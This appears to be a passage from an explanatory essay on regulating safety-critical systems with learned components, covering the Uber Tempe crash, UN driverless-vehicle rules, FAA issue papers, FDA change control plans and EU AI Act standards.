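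The most practical remedy is to separate the parts that need frequent patches from those that need safety approval. If the radio unit runs on its own computer and can send the braking program only a request to stop, engineers can patch the radio without having the braking program approved again. IEC TR 63069, a technical report from 2019, similarly advises protecting a plant's safety functions inside a secure environment, but it is guidance, so nobody can claim conformity with it. The Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to deliver security fixes separately from new features where technically feasible, which at least keeps the change small.

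Another remedy is to match the amount of recertification to the size of the change. Common Criteria already allows minor changes through a "maintenance update" and requires a new evaluation only for major ones, but the record is not encouraging. Janovsky and Jancar's team examined 25 updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One fixed three vulnerabilities three years after the product was certified, although all three had been public before certification. Several others dismissed a vulnerability as outside the evaluated scope and gave the reasoning in a document that isn't public. After Roche's discovery, some products certified by Germany's security agency had to be recertified with corrected software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. The EU's own version of Common Criteria, in use since 2025, lets laboratories evaluate a developer's patching process in advance, which should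 shorten the wait.

Some regulators have gone further in addressing software updates. The US medical device regulator generally lets manufacturers install security patches without a new review, as long as the patch doesn't otherwise affect the device's safety. UN rules on vehicle software require carmakers to have an approved system for managing updates and to check whether each one affects the vehicle's approval. NSA and CIRG both recommend cryptographic agility, in which designers leave enough memory and processing power to replace a cryptographic algorithm without replacing the device.

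These remedies work poorly when the vulnerability is in a neural network's weights. If someone publishes a sticker pattern that hides people from the truck's camera, the manufacturer has to retrain and retest the network because it can't patch a separate unit. Meanwhile, the site manager can limit the truck to 2 metres per second and rely on the laser scanner to detect people.

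## What happens where no prescriptive requirement exists

No standard requires the site manager to slow the truck to 2 metres per second while the manufacturer retrains its network, so someone has to choose that speed and take responsibility for it. Engineers who work with learned components often face this situation. What they do next depends mostly on whether the law lets them proceed when no specific rule covers their product.

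| Regime | What a company may do when no specific rule applies | Who examines the evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
| US road vehicles | Go ahead, subject to state law | No federal agency, though some states do |
| US aircraft | Wait until the FAA accepts a means of compliance | The FAA |
| US medical devices | Wait for authorisation, for most devices that diagnose or treat | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
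| EU products | Meet general legal requirements by a method of its own choice | The manufacturer or, for some products, an independent body |

### Self-certification and the Tempe collision

NHTSA sets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which prescribe equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal official approves a model before it goes on sale. NHTSA can require a recall for a safety defect even if the vehicle meets every standard. The states license drivers and decide who may use the roads. This division is based on the assumption that the driver and the vehicle are separate.

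On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle belonging to Uber killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo SUV with an automated driving system that was still under development. One employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did:

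| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the pedestrian | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or driving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
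| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, but the software holds back the brakes for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, so an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the pedestrian from about 107 metres away, and none of them failed. But the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so it repeatedly treated someone walking steadily across four lanes as a new object with no history of movement. It also treated every unknown object as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

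Uber's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers, and Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies.

Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. At the car's speed, about 45 mph, a stop within those limits takes roughly 42 metres. The car was still nearly 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped if the software had correctly predicted the pedestrian's path even that late.

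By the time the software detected the emergency, the car was about 22 metres away. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary hard braking. The driver got no warning during the pause. If the permitted braking could still prevent a collision after that second, the car would use it. If not, the car would only sound an alarm and slow gradually, so it braked less hard in the most dangerous situations. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. If it had braked that hard at once, allowing 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond, it would have hit her at about 14 mph.

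The Volvo came with factory-installed automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it controlled the car. Volvo and Uber regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber found a way to keep Volvo's system available during automated driving.

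That left the person in the driver's seat, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until the last second. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The driver had completed the same test route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had earlier removed the second employee from each car, and managers rarely looked at the recordings from the camera that filmed the driver. Even so, they had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in less than a year. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

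None of this broke a federal vehicle standard. Emergency braking was optional equipment, so switching it off didn't affect the Volvo's compliance. NHTSA invited developers to submit voluntary safety reports on 12 topics, but it did not evaluate them. By late 2019, 16 developers had submitted one, while California alone had issued 62 permits for testing with a driver on board. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* says many of the reports lack meaningful technical information. Arizona did not require an application for such tests, and the NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors in the crash.

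Pennsylvania, by contrast, published testing guidance in July 2018, and its officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced it. Developers testing above 25 mph need either a second employee in the front of the car or extra training for the one who is there. The permit was also voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state applied, and officials asked each for more documents or explanations before granting it. Uber, one of the six, resumed road testing with two people in each car and a 25 mph limit.

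### Federal rules since 2018 and the UN regulation

In late 2026, as at the time of the Tempe crash, no federal standard specifies how well an automated system must drive. NHTSA has closed some related gaps. Since 2021, it has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and in 2024 it adopted a rule requiring new cars to have automatic emergency braking that detects pedestrians, originally from September 2029. It has also begun rewriting standards that assume a human driver, such as those on windscreen wipers and gear displays. Companies can apply for an exemption to leave out equipment that a standard requires.

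The agency still relies on reports, investigations and recalls to oversee the driving itself. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles after some had driven past stopped school buses. The recall system worked in that the company changed its software. But although every state already required drivers to stop for school buses, no federal official had to check that the cars could do so before they carried passengers.

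The United Nations has chosen to require evidence in advance. On 24 June 2026, its vehicle regulation forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a safety case and have a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the manufacturer must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data.

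These rules have two versions. The UN regulation is for countries, including Japan and the members of the EU, whose authorities approve vehicle types before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel "global technical regulation" suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the global technical regulation also requires a safety management system, a safety case, three kinds of testing, and monitoring after release. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must put it through its own rule-making process but does not have to adopt it.

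The UN regulation is not yet in force and cannot take effect before late January 2027. The UN notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July 2026, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months (United Nations, 2026). UN News had expected entry into force to take about a month.

The rules address several of the failings in Tempe. The NTSB believes that a safety management system would have dealt with all the safety issues in Uber's testing, although Uber expected to need four or five years to set one up fully. A safety case for that car would have had to account for jaywalkers. However, the approval covers vehicles for sale, and national and local permits will mostly still govern prototypes on public roads.

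"A competent human driver" is also a goal with no numerical threshold. American drivers kill about one person per 3 million hours of driving, so by the zero-failure bound a manufacturer would need about 9 million hours without a death to show that a new model does as well. No manufacturer will have that many hours before approval, so authorities will have to judge performance in selected scenarios, and different authorities may select different ones. Stefano Ammirati, of the international motoring federation, says in FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules should be seen as the start of an evolving framework, not as definitive validation of the technology.

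### An issue paper for a neural network

An aircraft manufacturer needs approval even for equipment that no existing guidance fits. The FAA handles these cases with *issue papers*, documents in which the agency and one applicant record a novel problem and agree on how to solve it. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this "applications first", whereas EASA prefers to write standards first.

Collins Aerospace used the procedure for its network that recommends cruising altitudes. It submitted a paper describing the network's design, intended use and operational design domain. The paper also covered the training procedure and how Collins had collected and selected the training data, and it included test results showing that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA accepted this as a basis for showing compliance, and the agreed method applies to several of the agency's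 equipment standards. The method made no concession for the network being only one component in a larger system.

The work took more than a year. Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins, told a conference panel that the network offered no new capability and that "the goal was to test the certification path itself" (Evans, 2025, *Certifying the Future*). The network replaced a conventional program that needed more computing power, but Collins could have kept that program.

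This made the evidence unusually easy to produce. Engineers who have a conventional program for the same task can use it to calculate the right altitude for as many test inputs as they like, whereas people have to label every image of a pedestrian. A level D function is allowed to fail about once in 1,000 flight hours, and 3,000 hours without a failure would be enough to support that figure. The limit for a level A function is a million times stricter, so it would take 3 billion hours of tests, which isn't feasible. The FAA can write an issue paper about anything, so it can use the same procedure for critical functions, but the kind of evidence that Collins supplied can't show that those functions meet the stricter limit.

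The FAA has paid for research into what might replace it. In July 2026 the agency published *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), which examines a hypothetical system. Cameras on the nose and both wings photograph the runway after touchdown, neural networks estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, and the autopilot steers it back to the line. Paul and colleagues assumed the function was level A to apply their method to a demanding case.

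The method replaces the objectives of DO-178C with an argument that a product has three "overarching properties". The FAA and NASA are considering these properties as an alternative means of compliance. *Intent* means that the requirements capture what the aircraft and the people in it need. *Correctness* means that the product meets those requirements in foreseeable conditions. *Innocuity* means that anything in the product beyond the requirements causes no unacceptable harm.

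Innocuity suits a neural network better than the old rule against code without a requirement, because nobody has to give a purpose for each weight. But it's still hard to demonstrate. Suppose the network has learned to find the centre line partly from tyre marks. An engineer would have to discover this reliance on tyre marks, then show that it is harmless on a newly surfaced runway. The three cameras don't solve the problem either, because snow on the runway would affect them all.

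Paul and colleagues find the results promising but say the approach needs further work to become robust and practical. The study is not FAA policy. How to produce evidence for a level A network therefore remains a research problem, and an applicant who proposed such a network today would have no accepted example to follow.

Another drawback of issue papers is that they settle one case at a time, largely out of public view. Bezzecchi and colleagues want regulators to publish more of this material for common uses of AI, so that other companies know what to expect. Ryan reports that EASA is moving towards more specific requirements for particular domains of aviation.

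### Medical devices that change after approval

The FDA must authorise most AI that diagnoses or treats patients, yet it has no general rule on how accurate such a device must be. A company usually shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, so the earlier product largely determines the standard the new one must meet. When the FDA authorises the first device of a new, moderate-risk kind, it sets conditions such as particular performance tests. Unlike an issue paper, these conditions are made public, and later devices of the same kind, including competitors', must meet them.

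Retraining used to be a problem because a significant change to a device generally required a new submission. Congress addressed this in 2022 by letting the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Under the agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, the company lists the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new submission. Anything outside the plan still needs the usual review. A draft guidance the FDA issued in January 2025 covers the rest of an AI device's life, including what companies should tell the agency about their data and how they might monitor performance after sale.

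Such a plan answers much of the objection that approval can't keep up with frequent updates, because the FDA reviews the method of updating instead of each update. But a poorly designed test can let small losses in accuracy add up. Suppose a network finds 95 percent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and the plan accepts any new version that is at most one percentage point worse than the version it replaces. After five updates, the network could be down to 90 percent and miss twice as many patients as the device that the FDA examined, even though every update met the plan's terms. Comparing each new version with the original device would prevent the losses from adding up this way.

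FDA guidance is not binding, so a company may propose another method. Most will follow the guidance, because a reviewer who has seen the method before is likely to have fewer questions. Carmakers treat "highly recommended" techniques in much the same way. The difference between binding and non-binding provisions is therefore smaller in practice than in law.

### Loosening supervision in stages

A regulator can also allow a product into use under supervision that loosens in stages. Suppose a state lets an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Physicians approve every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients, review the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then check a weekly sample.

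The zero-failure bound shows how much each stage can establish. If physicians find no errors among the first 100 patients, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 patients without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6 percent, which still allows up to 60 wrong prescriptions among the next 10,000 patients. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000, such as overlooking a rare allergy, has a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500.

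These figures also assume that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice four out of five, the 500 patients count as only 400 and the limit rises to 0.75 percent. If the same physicians then sampled 50 decisions a week, they would need another 65 weeks without finding an error to bring the limit down to 0.1 percent. The company would have to leave the system unchanged throughout.

The review schedule is probably enough for acne if the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, because most errors would then do limited harm. That restriction would protect patients better than the 500 reviews, and it would work from the first day. The same schedule would be a poor basis for letting an AI system prescribe blood thinners, where an error rate of 0.6 percent could kill people. If the acne scheme went well, people might be tempted to treat the schedule as a proven template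 and forget the short list.

### Late standards in the European Union

The EU has rules for high-risk AI but lacks most of the technical detail. The AI Act requires these systems to have, among other things, suitable training data, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. It leaves the methods to harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply. Where no such standard exists, a company must still comply, but it has to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and defend its answer.

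The European Commission originally asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish by April 2025, and they missed the date by a wide margin. The main drafts are divided by subject:

| Draft | Subject |
|---|---|
| prEN 18286 | Quality management |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18229, in two parts | Logging, transparency and human oversight; accuracy and robustness |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity |
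| prEN 18283 | Bias |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of data |

In October 2025, the draft on quality management became the first to reach public enquiry, the stage at which national bodies comment and vote. That month, CEN and CENELEC decided that drafts which pass the enquiry could skip a further vote, and aimed to have the main standards available by the last quarter of 2026. A finished standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

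In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk requirements because companies would have had to comply before they had standards to follow. Parliament and the national governments agreed on fixed dates in a compromise reached in May 2026. The requirements for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment and the control of critical infrastructure, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The compromise also exempts machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and leaves the Commission to add rules on AI under the Machinery Regulation.

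That regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and would cover the yard truck. It requires an independent body to assess products whose safety functions have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the manufacturer follows a harmonised standard. A machine of this kind must not act beyond its defined task and area of movement. It must record data on its safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at any time.

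It is less clear which networks count as self-evolving. A system that keeps learning in the yard plainly does. A network that the manufacturer trained and then froze no longer evolves, but its behaviour did come from machine learning, so a cautious manufacturer would ask the independent body before assuming it was exempt. That body will have little to assess the network against until ISO/IEC TS 22440 is finished. The easiest way to avoid this problem is to keep the network out of the safety function and have the laser scanner and its short program control the braking, so the regulation favours conventional safeguards without prescribing them.

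### Gathering evidence or letting each firm decide

Some engineers and regulators think detailed rules should wait while a technology is young. Early rules can be wrong and hard to remove. The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, advises against AI in an entry written for quite different programs. American vehicle standards assumed for decades that someone would sit behind a steering wheel. The Collins approval shows the benefit of waiting, because the FAA learned what evidence a network can provide by working on a product that could do little harm. Pennsylvania's guidance was arguably better for drawing on an accident, since few people in 2016 would have thought to specify how many employees should sit in the front of a self-driving car.

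The opposing view is that without prescriptive requirements, each company sets its own safety standard and the public bears the risk. The Tempe crash strongly supports this view because little of what went wrong was new. Pedestrians have always crossed roads in the wrong place, and psychologists had known for decades that people are poor at monitoring reliable machines. A regulator in 2018 couldn't have specified how accurately a network should recognise pedestrians, but it could have told developers not to switch off a working safeguard without replacing it. That rule would have suited any design and needed no further research.

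Waiting also produces evidence only if someone collects it. The FAA had Collins's data before it agreed to the method, and Pennsylvania's officials questioned every applicant before they granted a permit. NHTSA received voluntary reports from a minority of developers but did not evaluate them, and Arizona had nothing comparable. All these cases lacked detailed rules, but they differed in whether a company had to convince an outsider before it exposed people to the risk, and in how much harm a mistake could do at that stage.

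Supporters of the American approach to cars can answer that advance approval also has drawbacks. Collins spent more than a year on a function that pilots could do without. If robotaxis prevent injuries, as Waymo's record suggests, a similar delay for each new model would leave more people in cars with human drivers. This argument is serious for vehicles with a good record over many millions of miles, but much weaker for a prototype like Uber's, which nobody had yet shown to be safer than a human driver. In Pennsylvania, all six developers applied for a permit that they didn't need, which suggests that a modest check need not drive developers away.
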